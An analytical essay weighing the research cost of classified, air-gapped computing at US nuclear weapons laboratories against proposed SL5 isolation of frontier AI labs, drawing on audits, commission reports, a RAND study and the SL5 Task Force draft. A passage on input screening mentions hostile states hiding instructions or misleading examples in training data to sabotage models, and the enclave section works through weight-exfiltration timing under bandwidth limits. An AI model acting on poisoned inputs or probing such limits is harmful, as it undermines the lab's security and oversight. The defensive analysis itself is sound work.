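# What classified computing costs weapons-laboratory research, and what it implies for isolated AI training

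## How classified computing works at the weapons laboratories

The United States designs and maintains its nuclear weapons at three laboratories: Los Alamos in New Mexico, Lawrence Livermore in California, and Sandia, which has sites in both states. Contractors run them for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), an agency within the Department of Energy (DOE). Scientists at the laboratories do much of their computing on classified networks, which hold secret data and have no connection to the internet. Only people with a security clearance may use these networks, and only from approved rooms. Scientists, government auditors and advisory panels have recorded lost time, late software, narrower collaboration and missed recruits as a result of these restrictions, but opinions differ on how large these effects are.

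The laboratories' record is relevant to AI companies, which may face a similar choice. A company could build and train its best models on an isolated network to stop a hostile state from stealing them, but it would first want to know how much this would slow its research.

### From testing to simulation

Los Alamos and Livermore design the explosive package of a nuclear weapon. Sandia develops the non-nuclear components and integrates them with the rest. The laboratories could check a design by exploding it underground until the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) now assesses the stockpile using old test data, non-nuclear experiments, inspections of ageing weapons and computer simulation. *Information Security* (2010), an audit by the congressional Government Accountability Office (GAO), calls the classified supercomputers a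 "computational surrogate" for testing.

The laboratories still rely on simulation in place of full nuclear tests. During a debate in late 2025 about resuming full tests, Losey (2025) reported in *Experts* that specialists warned other countries would test too and use the chance to catch up. The underground explosion that NNSA (2026) announced in September 2026 was chemical and was meant to improve the detection of small nuclear blasts.

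The work needs very large machines. In 2010 the laboratories had twelve classified supercomputers, the fastest with a peak of 1,280 trillion operations per second. El Capitan, which Livermore installed in 2024, has a peak about 2,200 times higher. Even on a machine of that class, the largest single calculations take weeks to months, according to a 2023 study by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. Secrecy therefore doesn't cause all of a weapons scientist's waiting, since the same job would take as long on an unclassified machine of the same speed.

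The rest of the work is mostly programming. Most of the simulation codes date back many decades, as Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory notes, and they must run well on each new generation of hardware. Sandia alone has 31 code teams with more than 200 developers (Strack and Warnock, 2023, *Advanced Simulation and Computing DevOps Unified Environment at Sandia National Laboratories*). Sandia wants those teams to adopt a common set of 34 compilers, debuggers, libraries and other software products that spans its open, secure and classified networks.

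### Networks, clearances and rooms

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory divides its computers by where users can connect from, according to a user guide current to February 2026. Scientists with an account can log in to the unclassified "collaboration zone" from anywhere on the internet. The "restricted zone", also unclassified, requires a connection from inside the laboratory or through its remote-access service. Users can reach the classified machines only from Livermore's own classified network or from a secure DOE network that links to it. El Capitan is one of the classified machines. Tuolumne, which has the same processors and about a tenth of the peak speed, is in the collaboration zone.

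A laboratory can also switch a machine from unclassified to classified work. Livermore first ran unclassified science on its Sequoia supercomputer and then, as Johnston (2013) reported, dedicated it to classified work for the weapons program.

Los Alamos likewise keeps its classified network separate from its other systems. According to GAO's *Information Security* (2009), that network had about 3,800 users and more than 3,900 computers and devices, at a laboratory with over 12,000 staff. The classified supercomputers at the three laboratories are isolated from the outside world, but dedicated lines connect them to one another, so a cleared scientist at Sandia can run a job at Livermore.

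Electronic Design's *Air-Gapped Networks (Part 1)* defines an air-gapped network as one physically isolated from any unsecured network. Livermore's classified network does not quite fit this definition, because a one-way electronic link carries files into it from the unclassified side. No electronic link carries anything back.

Scientists need a clearance to use the classified machines. For nuclear weapons secrets, this is normally DOE's Q clearance, which requires US citizenship and a federal background investigation, according to a job notice from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Access also requires need-to-know, meaning that the person's job must require the particular information, according to training material from Sandia National Laboratories. Weapons data carry further need-to-know labels, called Sigma categories, so two cleared colleagues may be unable to discuss a problem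 in full.

Much classified work takes place in vault-type rooms, which have their own sensors and alarms. The supercomputing center at Los Alamos National Laboratory is a vault-type building of 300,000 square feet with hundreds of office spaces. Scientists with desks inside can reach the classified network immediately, while a scientist who works elsewhere has to walk there for each session and walk again to get anything left on the unclassified network.

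The phone ban often mentioned in accounts of this life is now only partial. According to a security briefing from Sandia National Laboratories (2025), staff may bring phones into Limited Areas, a category of controlled space, with Bluetooth and Wi-Fi off, but not into rooms marked as Secure Space. Sandia has also begun to offer unclassified Wi-Fi in one building with vault-type rooms, which it expects to reduce paper use and documentation errors.

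### Moving a file

The strictest daily control is on file transfers. In Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's published manual for its transfer service, the procedure differs sharply depending on the direction of the transfer.

To bring a file in, a user copies it to a server on the unclassified side. Software queues it within five minutes and sends it over the one-way link, and it usually arrives within 10 to 15 minutes. A computer coordinator approves the user's account once, and the approval does not expire.

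To take a file out, the user needs permission from a division or department head, must specify the kinds of files in advance and must renew the account every year. This process covers only text files, and images and films have a separate one. A derivative classifier, an employee with authority to judge whether material is secret, inspects each file. To examine the contents closely, the classifier must first copy the file to another secure machine, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's instructions for reviewers. After approval, an operator carries the file between machines on magnetic tape, a method that a Livermore bulletin calls "sneakernet". The transfer takes one to two hours, not counting the review.

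Moving files between unclassified and classified systems has been harder in other parts of government. Users of a Defense Department computing service long had to burn the files to CDs by hand (Mohseni 2025, *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers*).

### The same bug on two networks

Suppose a simulation crashes because of a fault in a software library it uses, and the library's authors, who work at a university, have already released a corrected version. On an open network, the simulation's developer can log in from home, reproduce the crash with a short test job, search online for the error message, download the new version, rebuild the code and rerun the tests. If the new version fails too, the developer can send the library's authors the crash log. The task might take an afternoon.

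Suppose the crash appears only with classified input, so the developer has to work on the classified side. The example is hypothetical, but the transfer times come from Livermore.

| Step | Open network | Classified network | Time added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the machine | Log in from anywhere | Go to an approved room on site | Minutes, or a commute |
| Reproduce the crash | Run a short test job | Run the same job | None |
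| Look up the error | Search on the same screen | Search on a separate unclassified computer | Minutes per search |
| Get the corrected library | Download it | Download it on the unclassified side, pack it into one archive, send it over the one-way link, unpack it | 10–15 minutes per crossing |
| Rebuild and test | Run the tests | Run the same tests | None, if compilers and other libraries are current |
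| Send the authors a crash log | Attach it to a message | Strip out secret content, get a classifier's review, wait for the tape | The review, then 1–2 hours |
| Give the fix to colleagues on the open side | Upload it | Repeat the review and the tape transfer | The review, then 1–2 hours |

Moving three files in and two out would add 30 to 45 minutes of inbound waiting, two to four hours of outbound waiting, and two reviews. An afternoon's task would end the next day, or later if the classifier is busy. The developer can do other things while waiting, so the lost working time is shorter than the delay.

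The total delay depends mainly on the number of crossings. A corrected library often needs newer versions of other libraries, and a developer who discovers these one failed build at a time needs a crossing for each, while one who brings over the complete set at the start needs only one. Finding the bug on an unclassified machine such as Tuolumne, using harmless test data, is better still because it avoids nearly every added step. The slow cases are bugs that depend on secret data and need outside help.

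### Productivity cost and capability penalty

The productivity loss from classified work is the share of research output that a team gives up by working under classified or isolated conditions. If a team would have finished ten studies on an open network but finishes eight on a classified one, the loss is 20 percent. The comparison assumes the same people, money and machines in both settings, only one of which ever happens.

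The loss can arise in four ways. The most visible is delay from transfers, reviews, trips to secure rooms and the occasional stand-down, an ordered halt to work while managers fix safety or security problems, such as the one at Los Alamos in 2004. The second is tooling lag, the time between a tool's general release and its arrival on an isolated network, during which scientists work with older software than their peers outside. The third is restricted collaboration, because uncleared experts cannot see the problem and cleared ones may lack need-to-know. The fourth is recruitment, because the laboratory loses some of the people it would have hired. This loss can matter even if nobody inside works more slowly, and it would not be measured by comparing the same staff in two settings.

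The channels also overlap, so adding up separate estimates would count some losses twice. For example, a missing library could be counted once as a late tool and again as an afternoon of file transfers.

The corresponding condition for AI is full isolation, which means developing, training and internally using models on a network with no outside connection. Proposals for it usually aim at Security Level 5 (SL5), the research organization RAND's term for protection that could plausibly stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Full isolation is stricter than the weapons laboratories' practice, because their scientists can develop and test code on unclassified machines, and at Livermore new software arrives over an electronic link. A fully isolated AI lab could not develop its models on connected machines, and its software would have to come in on physical media.

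The capability penalty is the number of months by which an isolated lab's models trail what the same lab would otherwise have built, so a lab could stay ahead of every competitor and still have a penalty. If isolation cuts the pace of progress by a share *c* for *T* months, the lab ends up roughly *c* × *T* months behind. A 10 percent slowdown over two years gives a penalty of 2.4 months, and a 30 percent slowdown gives 7.2. The formula assumes that progress falls in proportion to research output. That is probably too pessimistic where computing power limits progress, since a long training run, like a long weapons simulation, takes the same time on an isolated network as on a connected one.

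### What the evidence can measure

The firmest numbers come from audits and concern security and spending. GAO found that Los Alamos spent about $433 million on its classified network between 2001 and 2008, with annual spending rising from about $20 million to $80 million. GAO's auditors tested how well the network controlled access but did not try to measure how much research the controls displaced.

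The 2010 audit came closer to addressing the value of lost time. GAO found that only Los Alamos had analyzed what would happen if the classified supercomputers went down. NNSA and all three laboratories nevertheless rated the consequence as low, which by NNSA's definition means users have "flexible tolerance for delay". GAO was skeptical because so much depends on the machines. The rating suggests that managers thought weapons research could absorb an interruption, but it is weak evidence because a low rating also reduces the planning a laboratory has to do.

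Advisory panels focus more on staffing than on computers. The National Academies concluded that security concerns limit the hiring of foreign talent and urged NNSA to reduce administrative burdens. They also attributed the recruiting problem to industry competition and a shrinking pipeline of candidates, but did not estimate how much each cause contributes.

Scientists' own accounts give the most detail but do the least to separate the effects of security from other causes. *Cultural Barriers to Software Productivity Practices at Los Alamos* (Ferenbaugh, 2015) describes why the laboratory's code teams were slow to adopt modern software methods. Some of the biggest obstacles were cultural: physicists and computer scientists worked in separate organizations, managers rewarded new physics features over software quality, and most staff split their time among several projects. The paper does not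 list security as an obstacle, but its subject was culture, so the omission does not show that security was harmless. Still, the air gap does not explain all the old-fashioned software at Los Alamos.

Los Alamos National Laboratory staff promoting a large shared vault-type room said in slides that it would mean less security work for research staff and substantially higher "programmatic productivity", but they gave no figure. Output per researcher is hard to measure at the weapons laboratories because many of the results are secret, so outsiders cannot count them, and no unclassified laboratory does the same work for comparison.

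## The case that isolation drains research

People who think secrecy harms research point out that scientists make progress by reading one another's results, arguing about them and borrowing methods from other fields, while security officers protect information by limiting who can see it. Baker and Hamilton (2000), in *Science and Security in the Service of the Nation*, called this tension inevitable and traced it to the first days of atomic research, when the physicists Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi disagreed over whether to publish their work on chain reactions.

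In this argument, the losses also build on one another. Rules take time away from research, distrust lowers morale, and the people with the best outside offers leave. A laboratory cannot replace them quickly, because few people know weapons design thoroughly and newcomers take years to learn it. A modest daily burden could therefore do lasting damage that a count of hours spent on file transfers would not include.

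Most of the evidence comes from four official reviews. Two followed security scandals at Los Alamos, and Congress ordered the other two because it was worried about the quality of the laboratories' science.

### Morale at Los Alamos in 2000

On May 7, 2000, staff at Los Alamos noticed that two hard drives holding nuclear weapons data were missing from their vault. The drives belonged to the Nuclear Emergency Search Team, whose members would be sent to disable a terrorist's nuclear device. The drives turned up on June 16 behind a photocopier, inside the secure area but outside the vault. The laboratory was already under suspicion because the government had charged a former Los Alamos scientist, Wen Ho Lee, with improperly copying secret nuclear information from a secure computer. Prosecutors later dropped all but one of the charges.

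The energy secretary asked Howard Baker, a former senator, and Lee Hamilton, a former congressman, to review the incident. They interviewed dozens of people, sent a questionnaire and visited Los Alamos and Sandia. At Los Alamos they also held two sessions where weapons designers and members of the search team could speak without being named.

Baker and Hamilton concluded that the most worrying known consequence of the incident was its "devastating effect on the morale and productivity" of the laboratory. In their most concrete example of lost work, security rules had changed so often, and with so little consultation, that some employees could not run programs they needed, because the programs took longer than the time between bathroom breaks. Presumably nobody could leave a classified machine running unattended. One employee told them that the laboratory had lost half of its computing-science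 people in three years because of the emphasis on punishment. Baker and Hamilton printed the remark in a page of staff comments and gave no personnel figures.

Most of the damage they described came from the investigations. FBI agents moved into the scientists' workspace and put up crime-scene tape. Prosecutors questioned their colleagues before a grand jury, and some of those colleagues took out second mortgages to pay lawyers. A fire had also recently struck the laboratory. An air gap causes none of this, so the review is much better evidence about the harm from a security crisis than about the harm from working on an isolated network.

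The staff comments support the same conclusion. One employee wanted to remove everyone with an L clearance, a level below Q, from the weapons designers' building, because mixed clearances made it impossible to speak freely there. Another said that the government had relaxed security over the laboratory's objections. Both wanted a closed group, not openness to the outside world, with members who could trust one another and sensible rules that didn't change from month to month.

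### How bad security had been

Critics of the laboratories could answer these complaints by pointing to the laboratories' security record. In March 1999 President Clinton asked PFIAB, a board that advises the president on intelligence, to examine security at the weapons laboratories. A panel led by Warren Rudman, another former senator, reviewed about 115 investigations and reports from the previous 20 years. It found chronic security and counterintelligence problems at all three weapons laboratories, which earlier reviewers had repeatedly urged officials to fix. A House committee under Christopher Cox had reached a similar judgment a month earlier, as the Arms Control Association's *Science at Its Best, Security at Its Worst* reported. In 2000, after the hard drives went missing, Rudman complained in Nextgov's *DOE ignored year-old security report* (2000) that his findings had received too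 little attention because of infighting at DOE.

Rudman's findings weaken the case in one respect. If security was that poor, some of the new rules were overdue, and scientists would have resented even well-designed ones. But the findings also mean that the laboratories' strong scientific record before 1999 cannot show that tight security does little harm to research, because for much of that time their security was not tight.

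Five years later, GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005) described a long-standing attitude at the laboratory that safety precautions during hazardous experiments were too cumbersome and not really necessary. This is weak evidence about classified computing, though people sometimes cite it as proof that the scientists would grumble about any rule. The report also has a more relevant passage, in which laboratory officials said that employees had disregarded established procedures and then tried to cover up what they had done, both in a laser accident that partially blinded a student and in the case of two classified disks reported missing.

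The cover-up fits a warning from Baker and Hamilton that scientists who fear prosecution stop reporting their mistakes, which harms security as well as morale. An employee told them that DOE had once encouraged staff to report more violations, and that when the number of reported incidents shot up, officials began to pursue the people who had reported them. Baker and Hamilton therefore recommended ending the "zero tolerance" policy, but they also recommended stricter controls, including encryption, bar codes on classified media and tighter limits on access to the search team's data.

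### Rules, trust and paperwork

The second review covered every DOE laboratory, including those that do no classified work. Energy Secretary Bill Richardson set up the Commission on Science and Security in October 2000 under John Hamre, a former deputy secretary of defense. Its 19 members came from science, defense, intelligence, law enforcement and universities. They visited laboratories and reported in May 2002 that DOE's policies risked undermining both its security and its science.

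The commission gave several reasons. DOE's chain of command was so tangled that it was unclear who was responsible for security. The department had no systematic way to decide which assets most needed protection, and it spent money on security without considering how the measures would harm science. It also relied on a paper-based security system that overloaded managers and scientists with administrative work. Relations between scientists and security staff had badly deteriorated. Even so, the commissioners met no scientist who thought secrets were unimportant, and no security official who thought scientists could do without outside peers.

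After the two Los Alamos scandals, DOE imposed new measures on all its laboratories at once, Hamre wrote in *Science and Security at Risk* (Issues in Science and Technology). He considered many of the measures misguided or misapplied, and said they lowered morale most at the three weapons laboratories, where the crackdown was hardest. He compared the department's secrets to a few small islands in an ocean of unclassified work, and argued that DOE was guarding the islands badly by trying to guard the whole ocean. In *A Report of The Commission on Science and Security*, Witkowsky, the commission's director, blamed "poorly engineered" procedures for undermining creativity.

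Hamre wrote that classified science had once been a compartmentalized world of its own but had come to depend on unclassified science for new ideas. If so, a laboratory loses more by being cut off as the outside world gets better at the same subject. This is probably the commission's most important point for AI, where a lab's competitors, suppliers and university colleagues all work on closely related problems.

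The commission did not conclude that science and security are incompatible, but Spencer Abraham, Richardson's successor, had asked it from the start to reject the idea that more security must mean worse science. Hamre said that openness and security did not inherently conflict. The Los Alamos director had told Congress much the same in 2000, in testimony archived by FAS. DOE accepted most of the commission's advice, and the American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that the department had begun to implement 39 of the 45 recommendations.

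Ten years later the complaints about bureaucracy persisted. Congress had ordered a study of the laboratories from the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, which carried it out in two phases, each with its own committee. The first phase produced *Managing for High-Quality Science and Engineering at the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2012). Its committee met officials and congressional staff and talked with 20 employees at Sandia, 38 at Los Alamos and 42 at Livermore. It also held public sessions at Los Alamos and Livermore, which managers did not attend, and only ten people spoke at the two combined.

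The hundred employees were a small sample of a workforce of many thousands, and the committee did not choose them at random. Still, it concluded that the relationship between NNSA and the laboratories was so "broken" that it very seriously affected the laboratories' ability to manage for good science. NNSA had lost trust in the laboratories after past failures in safety, security and business practices, above all at Los Alamos, and had responded with detailed oversight. The procedures scientists had to complete before an experiment were sometimes so onerous that the system had become biased against experimental work.

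The committee recommended that NNSA, Congress and the laboratories stop giving safety and security special attention, because both had improved enough, and look for ways to reduce their cost. It did not say how much of the burden came from security. The burdens it described included safety reviews, accounting rules and restrictions on how the weapons program could spend its budget, all of which a laboratory with no secrets could also have had.

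Later reviews suggest that the burden changes with management. The National Academies' *Governance and Management of the Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2020) found that the relationship was clearly no longer the "dysfunctional" one an earlier panel had described. The classified networks were still isolated, so something else must have improved the relationship. The improvement may not have lasted. A review published by the Department of Energy (2024) found that decisions had moved from the laboratories to NNSA headquarters, where an emphasis on compliance was causing confusion, delay and aversion to risk.

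### Whether the science got worse

If secrecy and bureaucracy drain research, the laboratories' science should eventually suffer. The second committee looked for signs of this, but in the National Research Council's *The Quality of Science and Engineering at the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2013), it rated the basic science at all three laboratories as excellent.

The committee talked with staff at length, looked at the work of younger researchers and used publication data that the laboratories supplied. Over the previous decade, Livermore's papers in chemistry and materials had been cited more than the average for those fields. Among five DOE laboratories, Los Alamos had published the second most materials papers, after Oak Ridge. The committee also praised experiments at Sandia's Z machine, which uses huge electrical pulses to compress materials, and work at Livermore that settled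 a physics problem of long-standing interest to weapons designers.

Publication counts show that people at a weapons laboratory can do very good open science, but they don't measure how productive those people are in their classified work. The committee was also rating quality, and a laboratory could do excellent science while producing a fifth less of it than it might have.

The same committee thought the working environment was deteriorating. Younger staff complained that time-accounting rules seemed to limit their work on new ideas at home or on weekends. Scientists could also have trouble getting help from colleagues, who needed authorization to charge the time to a project. Several staff members said excessive safety bureaucracy had reduced the number of experiments at the Z machine.

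The committee's most direct statement about isolation came in a discussion of travel. The government had restricted attendance at scientific conferences after a spending scandal at another agency. The committee objected that scientists at the weapons laboratories were "already isolated from the broader world of science" by classification and the nature of their work, and that further limits would cut them off from recent advances and outside collaborators. The argument is sensible, but the committee did not test it by comparing scientists who could travel with those who could not, or classified groups with unclassified ones.

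Computing worried the reviewers more than most fields. The National Research Council's *The Quality of Management and of the Science and Engineering* (2014), a set of slides summarizing both phases of the review, called the science "healthy and vibrant" but reported signs of difficulty recruiting and keeping computer scientists, who could easily find lucrative jobs in industry. An AI company would recruit from the same pool of people.

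### Secrets that people carry in their heads

A weapons laboratory and an AI company have somewhat different things to hide. An AI company's best-known secret is its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model immediately, but they are one set of files, which a company can keep on a few well-guarded servers. The burden of isolation depends largely on whether the company wants to protect only those files or also what its researchers know.

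*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), examines the second problem. The study uses "algorithmic insights" to mean new techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, such as a more efficient model architecture or a better way to select training data. These insights exist in code, documents, messages and people's memories, and some are compact enough for a researcher to give away in a conversation at a party. A thief cannot run an insight like a stolen model, but with enough computing power and talent he can use it in every model he builds afterwards.

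The authors extended RAND's five security levels from weights to insights. The first two levels require little more than ordinary good practice. The third adds formal data classification, programs against insider threats and network segmentation, all of which a normal company could probably manage. The fourth and fifth start to resemble life at Los Alamos, with isolated, compartmented facilities shielded against electronic eavesdropping, government-standard vetting of staff, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Some of these measures may be impossible without government help.

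Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security and productivity to conflict more sharply at these two levels than they do when a company protects only its weights. A company can protect weights by restricting the machines that hold them, but protecting ideas requires restricting the people who know them, which affects much of their working day. The main tool is compartmentalization, which means dividing the research so that few people see all of it. Researchers outside a compartment cannot build on the work inside it, or warn the people inside that they have already tried the same approach and failed.

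Baker and Hamilton had noticed the same difficulty at Los Alamos, where weapons scientists left their building every day with the most sensitive information in their heads, and no guard or procedure could prevent it. They concluded that security depends on the commitment of the staff. If they were right, a company that demoralized its researchers to protect its insights would weaken its own security.

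RAND's growth figures give a rough idea of how much compartments could slow AI progress. Better algorithms have increased effective compute, meaning what a given amount of computing power can achieve, about threefold a year. Spending on larger training runs has added roughly another fivefold a year. Together these give a fifteenfold annual gain, and algorithms account for about 40 percent of it on a logarithmic scale. If compartments slowed algorithmic progress by a quarter and didn't affect the growth in computing power, overall progress would slow by about 10 percent, leaving capabilities 2.4 months behind after two years. If they slowed algorithmic progress by half, capabilities would be about five months behind. Both slowdowns are assumptions, since nobody has measured the effect of compartments on AI research.

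RAND did not measure it either. Its researchers held a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 with 20 experts in AI research, security engineering, hardware and software, half of whom took part remotely in their own time. Beforehand, the experts assessed what different kinds of attackers could do and how well each of the five levels would hold up, and noted where they disagreed or wanted changes. They also judged whether each method of theft was feasible and whether a company could counter it. The researchers combined these yes-or-no answers into five-point scores and followed up with interviews and a literature review.

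The experts rated theft through people, and through weaknesses in a company's own staff and procedures, as highly feasible for every class of attacker. This supports the claim that a company has to restrict people as well as machines. But the questions were about attack and defense, and nobody asked the experts to estimate how much research a company would lose through such restrictions, so the paper's prediction of a sharper conflict is a reasoned judgment. The paper leaves open whether the added security is worth the lost research. It also describes strong disagreement about whether society gains more from sharing or from controlling insights that improve AI broadly.

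Under the report's scheme, a company could pursue the fourth level for its weights and stay at the second for its insights, if it thought thieves were more likely to go after the weights. Researchers could then go on talking, traveling and reading much as they do now, while the trained models were much better protected. Full isolation gives up most of that flexibility, because the research itself moves onto the closed network.

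### Whether a lab would accept it

Some people with experience of high-security work doubt that an AI company would ever accept these burdens. They expect the isolation requirement alone to put companies off, even before anyone raises the equally demanding rules for suppliers. They have often seen organizations ask for very strong protection, refuse the only measures that would provide it, and then adopt something much weaker and treat it as equivalent. They argue that security strong enough to stop a determined state would practically shut a company down and let a competitor that had not tried it take the lead.

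The weapons laboratories are a partial counterexample. They have kept doing research behind an air gap, and the National Research Council judges much of it excellent. But the government pays for their work even when it is late, no private firm competes with them to design American warheads, and Congress can order them to accept the rules. None of this would be true of an AI company that isolated itself voluntarily, so it would have to expect the penalty to its research to be small, or persuade its competitors to accept the same one.

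## The case that the cost is manageable if isolation is planned

Some security specialists think an AI company could isolate its research without crippling it, as long as it starts preparing years before it has to. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that began in March 2025, is the main group working on this. Its core team leads about 100 engineers and specialists from AI labs, government and data center companies, and industry security leaders advise on its direction. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out the group's first draft standard.

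The Task Force wants labs to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. A lab would put up the buildings, order suitable chips and build up its security staff in advance. It could then switch to SL5 within six months of deciding it needed to (three to six months, according to the Task Force's web page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*). The draft covers only the measures that take longest to prepare, because a lab could not add them quickly.

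Thiergart and colleagues expect a lab to need this protection when it is close to fully automating AI research. By then, they argue, its best models will be worth more for the research they do inside the company than for what customers pay to use them. If so, the lab will lose less by isolating them than it would today. It would still give up some of the revenue that helps pay for computing power, since the isolated network cannot serve the public, but it could presumably keep selling weaker models from connected machines.

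### Borrowing selectively from government

Thiergart (2025), who co-leads the Task Force, shares some of the critics' worries. In *Security*, a conference talk, Thiergart said that the extreme compartmentalization typical of secret government programs would bring "prohibitive productivity costs" to AI companies. Government clearances take too long, many of the companies' technical staff are not US citizens, and hardly any engineers want to move to the desert to work beside a data center. Thiergart proposed reusing government methods where they fit and inventing new ones where they don't. These were impressions from dealing with the companies, and Thiergart offered no measurements of lost productivity.

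Both sides agree that running an AI company like a secret weapons program would slow it badly, but they disagree about whether anything less would stop the most capable states. The Task Force assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Skeptics would expect an adapted version of the weapons program's security to fail against that attacker, and nobody has yet tested this by attacking a working SL5 system.

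### How the design works

The outermost layer is an air-gapped network, on which the lab develops, trains and internally uses its models. It can cover several sites, including data centers and ordinary city offices, so engineers would not have to move to a remote location. Two devices from different manufacturers encrypt all traffic between sites in turn, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. Every computer on the network, and every desk with access to it, must be in a "Red Zone", a shielded, windowless room that follows the construction rules for US intelligence facilities.

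This network contains smaller isolated networks called weight enclaves. They hold the "covered models", those the lab considers powerful enough to need SL5 protection. Any work that touches the weights directly happens in an enclave, including training, fine-tuning, running the model and studying its internal workings. Only software that the lab has tested and cryptographically signed can run there.

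The rest of the air-gapped network is a wider zone for everyday research, where researchers and the AI models working for them can run experimental code that has not had a full human review. Model-written code runs in confined machines with few privileges. People and programs in this zone can query a covered model but cannot access its weights.

Hardware at the edge of each enclave also limits how fast data can leave. Weights are much larger than text, so a limit can let answers out while making theft of the weights extremely slow. Suppose the weights fill 2 terabytes and the limit is 1 gigabyte an hour. Copying them out would take 2,000 hours, or about 83 days, even if nobody noticed. At four bytes for each token (a word or piece of a word), the same limit would allow about 70,000 tokens of text a second.

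That is plenty for human researchers but perhaps not for a lab that has automated its research. If 10,000 AI agents each wrote 50 tokens a second, they would produce about 7 gigabytes an hour, and a limit high enough for them would let a thief take the weights in less than 12 days. Thiergart and colleagues suggest deleting a model's intermediate reasoning before its answer leaves the enclave, or summarizing results inside. If reasoning made up nine-tenths of the text, deleting it would allow a lower limit, and the theft would take about 116 days. They also suggest having the strong model send out only a plan for weaker models in the wider zone to carry out. This reduces outgoing data the most, but weaker models would do more of the research.

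The Task Force has not yet chosen a limit. All the figures in this example are illustrative.

### What would change for researchers

| Task | Under the SL5 design |
|---|---|
| Write code and try out an experiment | Largely unchanged in the wider zone |
| Ask the best model for help | Allowed, within the enclave's speed limit |
| Work with colleagues at another site | Allowed over encrypted links, but without video calls |
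| Use a phone or wireless headset at a desk | Banned in Red Zones |
| Change code that handles the weights | Test and sign each version first |
| Examine a covered model by typing commands to it live | Banned in enclaves |
| Bring in a dataset, paper or software library | Wait in a separate staging area for screening |
| Move a trained model to another site | Carry it on encrypted drives |

The design protects trial and error, the most common research activity. A researcher whose experiment crashes in the wider zone can find the bug, fix it and share the fix with colleagues on the same network without crossing the air gap. Crossings accounted for most of the added time in the earlier Livermore example. Here the researcher would need to cross only to get something or consult someone outside.

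The ban on interactive coding would be hardest on people who study how models work internally. They often run a few lines of code on a model, look at the result and decide what to run next. The draft doesn't say how long testing and signing would take, but if each change took 15 minutes, a researcher who made 40 small changes in a day would wait ten hours. The researcher would have to work differently, perhaps by preparing many variations at once. Researchers could also develop a method on a less powerful model outside the enclave and use the covered model only at the end, much as a Livermore scientist can find a bug on an unclassified machine first.

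Engineers who write the lowest-level software could have a similar problem. The chips in an enclave would check the signature on every program, down to the individual mathematical operations that make up a training run. Signatures may not be enough, because a thief could combine approved operations into a sequence that leaks data. One proposed defense is to allow only fixed bundles of operations that the lab has already checked. That should suit a lab that runs the same training recipe for months, but a researcher inventing a new recipe would need new bundles checked.

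Read literally, two of the draft's access rules would also remove most of the wider zone's flexibility. Anyone who uses the network, even the wider zone, must do so from a Red Zone. Only people at the highest of the Task Force's five vetting levels, which the draft describes as one for custodians of the weights, may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorized people must be present at all times. A researcher who only runs experiments in the wider zone would therefore need either a custodian's clearance or an escort all day. The Task Force may have had only the enclaves in mind, but it wrote the escort rule for every Red Zone.

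The screening rule covers anything an AI model might read, including training data, test questions, code, images and video. A hostile state could hide instructions or misleading examples in this material to sabotage the lab's models. Automated detectors would check everything, and people would review all or a sample of what the detectors flagged. If a detector wrongly flagged one document in a thousand, a delivery of 10 million documents would leave 10,000 for people to read. Livermore's quick inbound transfers are therefore a poor guide to how long an AI lab would wait for training data.

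Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best available detectors are inadequate against sophisticated attackers and that fixing this will take research breakthroughs. Until then, a lab would accept the delay in return for partial protection. It could reduce the number of deliveries by bringing in large datasets long before it needed them.

### Training across several sites

The design could have its largest effect on training runs that use more than one data center. Each site computes changes to the model's weights, and the sites then exchange these updates to keep their copies of the model identical. The updates can be as large as the model itself, and in ordinary training the machines exchange them many times an hour.

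The draft standard confines each enclave to a single facility and forbids direct network connections between enclaves. Data too large to send under the speed limit has to travel on encrypted drives. With the illustrative figures above, a 2-terabyte update would take 83 days to send over the limited connection, so the lab would have to use a courier. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites doing reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) could exchange updates once a day by physical delivery, but they concede that training across sites may prove infeasible under the rule.

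RAND's growth figures allow a rough estimate of how much progress a lab could lose this way. A lab with two data centers of equal size that can use only one for its main training run loses half the computing power for that run. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, as those figures imply, that loss sets the lab back about three months. A lab with four equal sites that could use only one would lose about six months. These are probably overestimates, because the other sites could still run experiments or serve the lab's own staff. Even so, the loss could be as large as that from a substantial slowdown in everyday research.

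A lab could avoid the problem by putting enough computing power in one place, but it has to decide this years ahead. This is the Task Force's strongest argument for planning, since a company that has already spread its chips over several sites cannot quickly bring them together.

The alternative is to send the weights over an encrypted connection. The Task Force has not decided whether any long-distance connection, even one with several encryption devices in series, is safe enough against the most capable states. The draft already relies on two devices to protect research code and results sent between offices. If the Task Force decided that such links were safe enough for weights too, it could relax the rule and remove most of this cost. If it stopped trusting them entirely, even offices in different cities could have trouble sharing a network.

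### Preparing before isolation

*Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO* is a short online post by Yonatan Cale for companies' heads of information security. Cale thinks a lab could begin preparing for an air gap right away, with little effect on its developers, by starting projects that it can pause before the disruptive final step. For example, a lab could install the extra network cables an isolated system would need and leave them unused, so that the building work is done before the lab isolates.

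Cale also suggests that the lab find out, with employees' consent, which websites they use and look for a substitute for each. It could download Wikipedia, for example, and buy some employees a separate personal computer for social media to see whether they like it. The security chief can treat each website as a small project, rank the projects by importance, and delegate them.

A lab that knew in advance what its staff relied on could bring it all in at once and avoid the repeated file transfers in the earlier Livermore example. But a list of the websites staff use this year will not include software released next year, and it is little help in estimating how much people gain from asking an outside expert a question.

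Cale's third proposal is to test secure ways of working before they become compulsory. For example, the lab could release a simple version of a safer way for engineers to use model weights. If the engineers said it caused too much friction, they could go back to their old methods while the security team improved it. If the lab waited until the threat was urgent, it would have to force everyone to use whatever the team could build quickly. For an air-gapped network, Cale thinks a more realistic test would be an experiment with a new office for people who prefer to work from home.

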